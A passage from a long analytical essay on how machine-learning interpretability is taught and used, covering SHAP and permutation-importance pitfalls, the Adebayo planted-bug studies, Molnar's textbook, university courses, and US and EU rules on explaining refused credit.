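Another plot shows that possession generally raises a team's predicted chances but lowers them for some teams that scored only once. The course suggests that the judges may be penalising teams for scoring so little with so much possession. But the plot is evidence only about a model trained on 96 records, not about the judges. Working data scientists also misread SHAP plots, so it is unfortunate that beginners see this kind of reasoning in an example.

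### Experiments with planted bugs

If explanations are good for debugging, they should reveal a deliberately planted bug. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this on image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For images, these methods produce heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

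One deliberate bug came from training a network to tell birds from dogs with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The heat maps showed this, because each method's map of a full picture closely matched a map of what it highlighted in the background alone, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

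They also recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Each of the three ratings below is the median for a different heat map method.

| Bug | What the heat maps showed | Median ratings |
|---|---|---|
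| None | – | 4, 4, 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | Reliance on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Wrong labels on some training pictures | Almost the same maps as with the right labels | 1, 2, 1 |
| Random numbers in place of some trained weights | With several methods, almost no change | Testers rejected the model |
| Pictures of a kind the model was not trained on | Sometimes similar maps to a suitable model's | Testers did not recommend it |

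Testers were most decisive about the bugs that the heat maps revealed least. They could see the model giving dogs the wrong breed, and they mostly gave this as the reason for their ratings. When the backgrounds were misleading and the heat maps revealed the problem, the ratings fell but varied widely, and some testers still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions in a subject they know less about than dogs.

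A tester who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows what to look for in a heat map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without any such suspicion. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and gave one class in each dataset an irrelevant marker (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as flawed if adding the marker to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class.

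When the picture contained the tag or stripes, heat maps from flawed models highlighted them. But heat maps from sound models often highlighted the tag too, although those models did not rely on it. So an engineer who sees a bright patch over a hospital tag can't conclude that the model uses it. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

On pictures without the tag, three of the four methods produced rather different heat maps for the flawed and sound models (similarity of 0.32 to 0.42). Engineers normally have no sound version of their model to compare it with, so they couldn't use this difference to spot a flaw.

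They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed model. Some got a warning about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
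| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Score for concepts the user names | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3. That helps somewhat, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a check that leaves people undecided about a broken model is not good enough to rely on. Only the group with both a warning and concept scores rejected the model.

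Other researchers disagreed about how to interpret such tests. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, a paper from the same year, proposed a different way to score explanations and argued that some may detect unknown misleading signals after all. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had already cautioned that the usual evaluations might not apply to real debugging.

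It is also unclear how far these results apply to Becker's students, who work with tables. The hospital tag was hard to find because any part of the picture could have been the problem. In a table, the tag would be a named column, and the software would list it whether or not anyone suspected it. That makes unknown problems much easier to spot, but only if the reader understands the column's name.

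### Kumar's objection, and what a rough tool can catch

Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values even for tables, partly because of how they treat duplicated information. In the earlier loan example, income contributed +0.17 to the score and debt contributed −0.13. Suppose the lender adds a third column, monthly repayments, which is always exactly 1% of debt, and the new model gives every applicant the same score as before. The three features can be added in six orders, and in each order, whichever of debt and repayments comes later contributes nothing.

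| Feature | Two columns | Three columns |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| Debt | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Monthly repayments | – | −0.06 |

No decision has changed, but debt now looks less than half as important, and even income's score has moved. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If one column is a protected characteristic and another matches it perfectly, two auditors could get different figures for the same model, depending on whether they count the columns separately.

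These figures assume that the software fills in missing columns with realistic values. If it draws them from all applicants instead, it will create people whose repayments don't match their debts, like the impossible taxi rides. Kumar and colleagues describe research by Slack and others showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones SHAP uses, so that the explanation looks fair. They also cite work showing that permutation importance is misleading because shuffling also creates unlikely combinations.

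One could reply that a debugging tool doesn't have to be exact. *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model* recommends looking for suspiciously important features, because they may be leaking the answer. Suppose the football data had a column recording who collected a trophy after the match. A model could use it to get all ten teams in the earlier table right, and shuffling it would cut the accuracy to about 0.5 on average. The column would have an importance of about 0.5 while the other features had zero, and it would stand out under any reasonable definition of importance.

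I think both sides are right about different uses. Kumar and colleagues' objection is a strong one against anyone who treats −0.06 as a measured fact, or who concludes that debt matters less than another feature because its bar is shorter. It matters much less to an engineer looking for one absurd result who will then check the data.

Duplicate columns can also hide large errors. If two columns leak the answer, a random forest may use both, and shuffling one leaves the other intact. Each can then look less important than a single leaking column would. So although a strange score is a good reason to investigate, ordinary-looking scores are weak evidence that the data and model are free of errors.

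### What students can do afterwards

The course teaches a lot for a five-lesson introduction. A student who finishes it can produce all these plots for a model trained on tabular data, mostly with a few lines of code for each, and can say what each plot measures and suggest reasons for its shape. The short code matters in practice, since there is survey evidence that engineers choose tools for ease of use.

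McCabe's notes include no task in which students check that an explanation is faithful to the model, repeat a SHAP calculation with a different baseline, or decide whether a model is fit to release. Becker presents debugging as a purpose of explainability, but the examples mostly involve working models, so students learn what the plots look like when a model has no serious problems.

Adebayo and colleagues' method would make a good sixth lesson. A student could copy the award column into the football model's inputs under a harmless name, retrain the model and see whether permutation importance exposes the leak. The student could then add a second copy, retrain and see whether permutation importance still exposes it.

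## Molnar's textbook and the courses devoted to interpretability

Someone who finishes Kaggle's course and wants to know when its plots mislead may well turn to Christoph Molnar's textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Molnar began it as a side project while working as a statistician in clinical research, after finding only scattered papers and blog posts on the subject. The third edition (2025) has 364 pages, and a free version is online. Molnar reports that instructors teach from the book and that data scientists at companies consult it in their everyday work.

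Molnar's textbook is mainly a reference book, and most chapters describe one method. It has an introductory part, followed by parts on readable models, methods for single predictions, methods for whole datasets, and neural networks. In *Introduction*, Molnar explains that the book leaves out the newest methods because nobody could keep up with everything researchers publish.

The method chapters follow the same plan, which has no exercises: a summary, an explanation without mathematics, the theory, an example with real data, strengths and weaknesses, and a list of software. Readers therefore get many more warnings than Kaggle's students do, but they have to arrange their own practice.

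### Three goals

The chapter *Goals of Interpretability* is new in this edition and sets out three goals: improving a model, justifying it and discovering insights. In a footnote, Molnar says that researchers who propose new methods rarely discuss which goals the methods serve, and admits that he didn't either in the first two editions. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a similar omission in their review of conference papers.

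Molnar once entered a competition to predict water supply, which involved two of the goals. Feature importance showed that the model relied most on snow in the surrounding mountains, so Molnar tried other sources of snow data and the predictions improved. The competition also required reports explaining the forecasts to hydrologists and officials. If a model forecasts a very dry year, officials may have to ration water, and they will want to check first whether the reasons for the forecast make sense.

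Justification covers more than compliance. A refused loan applicant may want to contest the decision, and a company may have to show a regulator that its medical device works as intended. Officials with no legal right to an explanation may also want to know whether to believe a forecast.

The third goal matters when a prediction alone doesn't tell people what to do. Suppose a phone company's model identifies customers who are likely to leave. The marketing team could send them all vouchers, but that would be a poor response if the customers were leaving because they got too many emails.

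In *Methods Overview*, Molnar matches methods to these goals. Two of the methods are new to this edition. Leave one feature out (LOFO) means retraining the model without a feature and measuring how much the error grows. A ceteris paribus plot shows how the model's prediction for one person changes as one feature changes.

| Goal | Methods that suit it | Molnar's cautions |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model | Readable models; methods for whole datasets, especially LOFO | Explanations of single predictions help mostly with unusual cases and large errors |
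| Justify it | Readable models, counterfactuals, ceteris paribus plots | SHAP and LIME may not suit high-stakes decisions |
| Discover insights | Methods for whole datasets, such as partial dependence plots | The model has to predict well, and conclusions from a readable model require an argument that its structure reflects the world |

The caution about SHAP matters because lenders and hospitals might want to use it for this purpose. Molnar, drawing on Rudin's case against explaining opaque models, argues that SHAP and LIME are themselves a kind of model built on top of the original model. A ceteris paribus plot, by contrast, contains only the original model's outputs. For the loan applicant who scored 0.54, an engineer could lower the debt in steps, run the model each time and see where the score passes 0.60.

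### The patients with asthma

Molnar uses the pneumonia model to illustrate the first goal, improving a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule held in the records only because doctors had treated patients with asthma sooner and more aggressively, and the model had no information about that treatment. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent new patients with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier ones alive.

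Molnar advises readers to check a model's performance before choosing a goal, because poor performance suggests that the model needs improving. This is sensible, but the pneumonia model and the model that predicted research grants could both have passed any test on existing records.

The researchers noticed the asthma rule only because they could read it. They also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody would see. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), later built a more accurate kind of readable model that lets doctors see and correct the effect of asthma.

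The example supports using interpretability for debugging, as Molnar says, and it is one of the few teaching examples in which an interpretability problem determines whether a model is released. It is a stronger argument for readable models than for SHAP. A SHAP plot of the neural network might well have shown asthma lowering the risk, but the researchers would still have needed a doctor to look at the plot and object.

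### What the book teaches about neural networks

The part on neural networks has five chapters. They cover the features a network learns, the pixels that influence a prediction, the concepts it has learned, inputs designed to fool it, and the training examples that affected it most. Much of this concerns networks that classify images. No chapter covers language models or mechanistic interpretability, although mechanistic work developed partly from some of the image research.

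*Learned Features*, a chapter that also appeared in earlier editions, introduces feature visualisation. To find out what a part of the network responds to, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and uses software to alter it until that part's activation is as high as possible. Searching for real photographs that produce high activation would be simpler, but if they all show a dog with a tennis ball, the researcher can't tell whether that part responds to the dog, the ball or both.

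The pictures can look like dog snouts or buildings, but that doesn't prove the network has learned those concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed Network Dissection to measure whether it has. They used 60,000 images in which people had marked the areas showing more than 1,000 concepts, from colours to street scenes. For each channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image, software marks the areas of highest activation and compares them with the areas people marked. The score is the area that both cover, divided by the area that at least one covers.

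Bau, Zhou and colleagues call a channel a detector of a concept if its score is above 0.04, quite a low threshold. Suppose that, over all the images, a channel's marked areas cover 100 pixels, the dogs cover 100, and the two overlap in only 8. The score is 8 ÷ 192, or about 0.042, so the channel counts as a dog detector. By this standard, one well-known network had 95 dog detectors, 91 of them in the same layer. In that layer, 193 of the 512 channels matched no concept.

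In another experiment, the researchers replaced a layer's 256 channels with mixtures of them, without changing the network's performance. Fewer of the new channels matched a human concept. So two networks can be equally accurate even if one is much harder to interpret, and accuracy tests can't show which one that is.

Molnar warns that these pictures can create an illusion of understanding. An engineer who learns that neuron 349 in layer 7 responds to daisies still doesn't know how thousands of such parts interact. Lee (2022) gave University of Washington students a similar warning in lecture slides that list "Cool visualizations" as an advantage of the method and the large number of neurons to interpret as a disadvantage.

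### Where control of advanced AI would fit

Molnar took the goals partly from a 2018 paper by Adadi and Berrada, which also listed "control". They meant finding errors and debugging, though the term sounds like the safety framing. Molnar therefore merged it into improvement.

Someone who wanted to know whether a capable AI system would remain under human control would have to pursue all three goals: insight, by learning what the system's neurons respond to; improvement, by correcting a dangerous tendency; and justification, by persuading a regulator that the system was ready. That division is workable, but it leaves out the central difficulty of how much anyone can conclude about untested situations.

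Molnar comes closest to this subject in the last chapter, *The Future of Interpretability*. One of its premises is that people can't specify a goal perfectly. A genie asked for world peace might kill everyone. In the computer game *Paperclips*, the player is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, and the situation soon becomes uncontrollable. Companies also have an imperfect goal, earning money for shareholders, and societies have added laws and regulations to limit the damage. Molnar argues that automation makes badly specified goals a bigger problem and that interpretability can partly compensate.

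AI safety researchers often start from the same premise, but Molnar draws a more commercial conclusion. Many people have told Molnar that they don't use machine learning because they can't explain the models to others, so Molnar expects interpretability to speed up adoption. Safety researchers more often want to know when a system should not be used.

Molnar also expects methods that ignore a model's inner workings to become dominant, because engineers can apply them automatically to whatever model they train. This expectation is reasonable for loan models, but such methods are less useful to anyone worried about behaviour that appears only in unforeseen circumstances. A post on GreaterWrong, a website for reading the forum LessWrong, where people often discuss AI safety, warmly recommends the book but describes its subject as "traditional, non AI safety interpretability".

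### Six dedicated courses

University courses on interpretability differ more in their stated purposes than in their methods. The University of Cambridge's *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence*, listed for 2026/27, has 10 hours of lectures and 6 of practicals. Lesia Semenova taught the graduate course *Interpretable and Explainable AI* at Rutgers University in spring 2026. Duke University's *Explainable Machine Learning* is part of a series on the online platform Coursera, and the University of Washington's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is a computer science course. Vladimir Estivill-Castro teaches a course on explainable AI at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. *Explainability in machine learning* (2025), by teachers from the universities of Edinburgh and Linköping, describes a sixth course.

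| Course | Stated aim | Reading | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | To do research on interpretability and apply it | Molnar, research surveys, mechanistic interpretability articles, a safety curriculum | Practicals 30%, project 70% |
| Semenova | To develop "judgment" about methods and claims | Research papers, including two on practitioners | Presentation 30%, participation 20%, project 50% |
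| Duke University | To build AI in line with "responsible AI principles" | Not in the university's description | Not in the university's description |
| University of Washington | None in the catalogue | None in the catalogue | None in the catalogue |
| UPF | To understand, apply and evaluate explanations, and know the rules on them | Molnar, another textbook, research papers | Provisionally labs 40%, exam or essay 20%, project 40% |
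| Edinburgh and Linköping | To choose explanations that answer stakeholders' questions | No set list in the paper | Two assignments and a project |

Cambridge's course links interpretability to safety most clearly. Its description calls explainability and interpretability "central technical pillars of AI safety", because opaque models make it harder for people to anticipate and correct bad behaviour before it causes harm. It also lists healthcare, scientific discovery, debugging and auditing as applications. Students learn SHAP and LIME, and practise mechanistic techniques such as ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes.

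The Cambridge course grades research skills more than safety judgements. For 70% of the mark, students choose a paper from a list, reproduce and extend its main ideas, and write a report of up to 4,000 words. A student might investigate a language model's internal computations or improve a heat map method. Neither project requires the student to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, although one course objective is to evaluate how the tools contribute to safety and where they fall short.

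Compliance is most prominent at Pompeu Fabra, where the second of six topics includes the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but the final project is to design and evaluate an explainable system, not to prepare documents for a regulator. Duke's phrase "responsible AI" could cover compliance, fairness or trust. The skills in its description are more specific, mostly implementing methods in Python, so a student could learn many of them without adopting any particular view of what explanations are for.

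Semenova's course has the most interesting order. In the second week, students read two studies of how practitioners use interpretability tools, one of them about data scientists' misunderstandings. Caruana's pneumonia paper comes in the fourth week, with readable models. Students don't reach LIME and SHAP until the sixth week, and in the seventh they study ways to manipulate both. Regulation comes in the thirteenth. By the time the students run SHAP on a project, they have good reasons to be suspicious of the result. It is unknown whether this makes them more careful at work.

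### A project that ends with a verdict

The Edinburgh and Linköping teachers argue that ordinary machine learning courses prepare students to apply models but spend much less time on how to explain a model's decisions. This complaint is consistent with the brief coverage in most general textbooks. The teachers also object that most tutorials are short and technical, and they cite evidence that professionals misuse interpretability tools because they misunderstand what the results can show. They claim that there was only one other formal academic course on the subject, which was out of date by 2025.

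Their own course has nine lectures and four programming workbooks. Each lecture on a method ends with three questions for discussion, such as how SHAP could be made to hide a model's bias. In the SHAP workbook, students predict which pupils will do badly at school. They have to say what a SHAP value of −1.5 means and whether SHAP values can express probabilities. For the assignment, they train a different model, study the pupils it misclassifies, consider whether a pupil's sex affects the decisions through other features, and explain the model in a paragraph without jargon.

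The final project takes at least 14 hours. Students choose their own data and model, apply at least two post-hoc methods, and try to convince an imaginary stakeholder to accept or reject the model. In one example, they must persuade a bank to reject a credit model. This project is closer to an actual release decision than any other exercise in the six courses, and it is good that students can argue for rejection.

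However, a persuasive report on a bad model could earn a good mark, because students choose the model themselves and the marker may not know whether it has a hidden flaw. The teachers recommend adding an exercise in which students identify what is wrong with deliberately problematic explanations. If the teachers also planted flaws in the models, they could check students' verdicts against known answers.

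One of their suggestions for communicating with stakeholders shows how easy it is to overclaim. They propose telling executives that, according to SHAP, credit history accounts for 40% of loan decisions, which suggests that the model matches traditional banking practice. But SHAP divides up scores, not decisions. A feature could have 40% of the total attribution and change very few outcomes, and as the monthly repayments example showed, adding a duplicate column can change the percentage without changing any decisions.

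The main evidence of whether the students learned anything is a questionnaire that 16 of them answered before they got their final marks. Fourteen had been unfamiliar with the subject beforehand. Twelve questions asked about the quality of the course, with each answer scored from −100 for "strongly disagree" to 100 for "strongly agree". The scores added up to 12,050, so if everybody answered every question, the average was about 63, a little above "agree". That is a good rating for a course, but it measures the students' satisfaction rather than how much they learned.

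The students also rated their own progress, and all 16 gave themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 for analysing when and why an explanation would help, but four gave themselves 3 or less for applying the methods. There was no test at the start, comparison group or follow-up, so the ratings can't show how much the course improved anyone's skill.

The projects are better evidence, since they show what students did. Everyone passed, and about 89% used at least three methods when two were enough, which the paper's abstract presents as confidence in analysing models from several perspectives. About 26% compared an opaque model with a readable one without being told to, which is perhaps the most encouraging result. Another 15% barely passed because they made too little use of the explanations in their arguments. These percentages can't come from 16 students, but they would fit a class of 27, in which case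 11 did not answer the questionnaire.

Most of those who used three or more methods compared SHAP with LIME, which the teachers interpret as a check that the importance scores were robust. Comparing them is useful, especially when they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence because both methods run the model on artificial inputs and can go wrong for similar reasons.

The teachers report that most students found interpreting the output the hardest part. This matters for engineers because software produces the plots, but someone still has to interpret them. The teachers have also given the course to data scientists in banks, but they analysed only the university students' responses.

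### Who takes these courses

Most of these courses are electives, and Cambridge's course accepts at most 20 students a year. The CS2023 guidelines make the main interpretability methods optional for undergraduates, so many working engineers have probably never taken a course on interpretability.

Duke's course is more accessible to engineers, since it is online and meant for data scientists and machine learning engineers who are new to the subject. Molnar's book is even more accessible, but engineers who consult a reference book at work tend to look up only the method they need. Molnar recommends that newcomers start with the chapters on definitions and goals and the overview of methods. Someone who goes straight to the SHAP chapter will miss the advice on which goals SHAP suits, as will anyone who learned from the first or second edition, which had no goals chapter.

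## A textbook for regulated industries and the laws it teaches

Engineers at banks, insurers and hospitals sometimes have to explain a model because the law gives someone a right to an explanation. Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) teach interpretability to these engineers in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*. Their book presents interpretability as a matter of legal compliance much more clearly than Géron's or Molnar's, where legal duties are one reason among several.

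Hall and colleagues begin with the EU AI Act (then still a proposal), US federal and state laws, product liability, and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. The rest of the first chapter covers how a firm should govern its models, including who is accountable for them and how to forecast their failures. Its case study is Zillow, a property website that lost hundreds of millions of dollars buying homes with the help of its own price predictions.

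The second chapter teaches interpretability, starting with readable models, then post-hoc explanation and the "stubborn difficulties" of using it in practice. The third chapter is about debugging and mostly teaches methods other than interpretability, such as software testing, studying the model's errors and comparing it with a benchmark model. Kaggle's course has nearly the opposite priorities. It puts debugging first and brings up the law in only one example.

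The book also presents interpretability as useful beyond compliance. In the practical half, readers work with credit data from Taiwan. They start with linear and additive models, then move on to constrained and unconstrained models in XGBoost, a popular package that combines many decision trees. Shapley values come late in the credit chapter, followed by a section on their problems. A later chapter on chest X-rays includes explanation as a debugging aid.

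### Grades from a readable formula

The interpretability chapter ends with a case study called "Graded by Algorithm", about British school exams. In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Schools sent the exam boards their teachers' predicted grade for every pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a formula to set the final grades.

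Ofqual's formula did not use predicted grades for large classes. It calculated a set of grades for each school, mostly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned them in rank order. If a tenth of a school's chemistry pupils usually failed, roughly the lowest-ranked tenth of the current pupils would fail, whatever grades their teacher had predicted.

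Pupils in classes of five or fewer kept the grades their teachers had predicted, which were generally higher than the formula's. Fee-paying schools tend to have more of these small classes. Nearly 40% of grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the formula four days after results day.

Ofqual published its method, and people could see without SHAP that a pupil's grade depended on how other pupils had done at the same school. They objected because they understood the formula. The case is good evidence that a readable model lets people find its faults, and that a model can be readable and still be unacceptable. Ofqual released the full technical details on results day, so most of the people who could have objected saw them only after the model was in use.

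### What a refused borrower must be told

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to know why. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, contains the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

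CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, is more useful to an engineer:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repaying loans would puzzle the applicant. "Age of automobile" is the example.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
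- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do.

This duty still applies in December 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn its explanation of how the duty applies to AI. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on the subject, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In one, the agency had warned lenders that using a model too complex to interpret did not excuse them from giving precise reasons, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains. In the other, it had warned them against choosing inaccurate reasons from its sample forms.

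The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons given for refusing credit. The most important for engineers removes the "effects test", under which a policy could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others, even unintentionally. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations have sued to overturn the amendments.

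Some states are asking for more. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data AI used in refusing them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

### One refusal, two lawful letters

The loan applicant in the earlier example scored 0.54, and the lender required 0.60. That model had only two inputs, so the lender had little to decide about the letter. Suppose the lender switches to a model that adds up points for five inputs. Approval requires 60 points, and the applicant gets 54.

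SHAP values are easy to calculate for a model like this. Each input's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that input minus the average points in a reference group, provided the software fills in missing inputs from that group without regard to the known inputs. The table shows the values calculated against two reference groups, all applicants and those who were only just approved.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | SHAP value | Average, just approved | SHAP value |
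|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 17 | 10 | +7 | 12 | +5 |
| Debt relative to income | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 | −4 |
| Time in current job | 9 | 8 | +1 | 15 | −6 |
| Recent credit applications | 7 | 10 | −3 | 10 | −3 |
| Payment record | 15 | 12 | +3 | 14 | +1 |
| Total | 54 | 50 | +4 | 61 | −7 |

To write the letter, an engineer picks the inputs with the lowest scores and translates them into plain reasons. Compared with all applicants, this person lost points for debt and recent credit applications. Compared with people who just got approved, the main reason is time in the current job, followed by the same two. A letter based on the first comparison would leave out time in the job, because there it counts slightly in the applicant's favour.

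The CFPB's commentary accepts both comparisons. The just-approved group is better for the applicant, who wants to know why the score fell short. If the applicant's points for time in the job rose to that group's average, the total would reach 60 and the lender would approve the loan. Raising the points for debt to the average would give only 58. An engineer who accepts the software's default reference group may never realize they have made this choice.

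Complex models pose a further problem because the commentary describes both methods in terms of an applicant's score on each factor. A scorecard provides these scores, but XGBoost and neural networks generally don't have a separate score for each factor, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The commentary also allows any method with "substantially similar" results, but a lender using SHAP would have to argue that its results are similar to those of a calculation it can't do for its model.

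Correlated inputs can also change the letter. If the lender recorded both total debt and monthly repayments, SHAP could split the −4 for debt into two scores of −2. Recent applications would then rank above both in the comparison with just-approved applicants. If the lender's software prints only the top two reasons, debt disappears from the letter, although it matters as much as before. The lender can prevent this by adding up the scores for related columns before ranking them, but somebody has to decide which columns belong together.

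Correlation between inputs can also put a false reason in the letter. Versions of SHAP that fill in missing inputs with realistic values can give a score to an input that the model doesn't use. For example, people who moved house recently may also have changed jobs recently, so time at the current address could get a negative SHAP score even if the model doesn't use it. The commentary forbids citing "length of residence" in that case, because the lender never scored it.

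The last step, choosing the words, takes care. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices with lists of reasons, including "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", which both fit the applicant here. But ticking the closest reason on the form isn't enough. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". If a model scored applicants by what they bought, the lender would need to give a reason about purchases, and "insufficient credit experience" would be false as well as vague.

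A lawful letter may not help the applicant much. "Length of employment" is a specific enough reason to satisfy the law, but the applicant can't tell from it how long they would have needed to be employed.

### The same applicant in Europe

EU law goes further on this point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, they can ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

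The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate CK's credit standing as too weak. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the dispute went on for years.

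On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that a company must explain how it actually reached its result, clearly enough for people to see what personal data it used and what part the data played. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The loan applicant, for example, might be told how many more years in the same job would have led to approval. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on each side.

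Articles 15 and 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement over the text had delayed a vote by member states.

The AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives a person harmed by a significant decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications and evaluating school exams (Euronews, 2025), so the Act covers both the credit models in Hall and colleagues' book and systems like the one Ofqual used.

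These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation delays sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and exams. The delay covers Article 13, which is in section 2.

It is unclear whether the delay affects Article 86. The article is in a different chapter, and the delay doesn't appear to cover it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are delayed. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face an argument about whether it can take effect yet, and would do better to rely on the GDPR.

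### Rudin's alternative

Many of these difficulties arise because a lender builds a model nobody can read and then has to give reasons for its decisions. Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should build a readable model from the start. An approximate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, and a wrong explanation harms the person seeking parole or refused a loan.

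The argument depends on whether readable models are accurate enough. Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, observed that for many datasets, a lot of quite different models predict about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if there are so many good models, at least one is probably simple. Breiman had concluded nearly the opposite, that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict.

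Some evidence from credit supports Rudin's view. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain opaque models that predicted who would repay a home equity loan. Rudin's team built a readable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried.

Rudin also worries about mistakes in the data. COMPAS, the rearrest prediction tool, uses 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms that long will contain at least one mistake. A prisoner needs only a minute to check a score based on age and past crimes, but has little chance of finding a typing error in a secret calculation with that many inputs.

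Rudin proposed a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. This seems hard to object to, since it would take an engineer a few days and the numbers would settle many arguments about accuracy.

Defenders of complex models reply that small differences in accuracy can matter at scale. For a lender with a million applications a year, a difference of one percentage point affects 10,000 decisions. They add that the Rashomon argument is weaker for images and text, and that some models that are readable in principle are too long for anyone to read.

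In the worked refusal, the lender's model was a scorecard that anyone could read, but the choice of reference group still decided whether time in the job appeared in the letter. Rudin's advice therefore doesn't remove every problem with giving reasons. It does let the lender publish the points for each input, so applicants can see exactly where they lost out without relying on the lender to select reasons. Lenders may resist this because competitors could copy the scorecard and applicants could game it.

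Hall and colleagues teach a middle position. One option in their credit chapter is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each input and a limited number for pairs of inputs, so an engineer can plot and inspect everything it does. Another is XGBoost with constraints, such as a rule that more missed payments can never improve a score. They also recommend pairing explainable models with post-hoc explanation. This seems the most sensible advice for ordinary lending data, and a lender that wants to use a less readable model should have to show the benefit.

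### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors, who look at the whole model rather than one refused applicant. For 15 years, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. It covers "model risk", the harm a bank can suffer from relying on a bad or misused model. An engineer who learned about bank model risk from a book published in 2023 therefore learned guidance that is now out of date.

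The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Banks should generally validate a model before its first use, which includes checking whether its design makes sense. For models that are hard to assess from theory, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" as a practical option. Interpretability is therefore a recognised but optional way to pass a release check at a bank.

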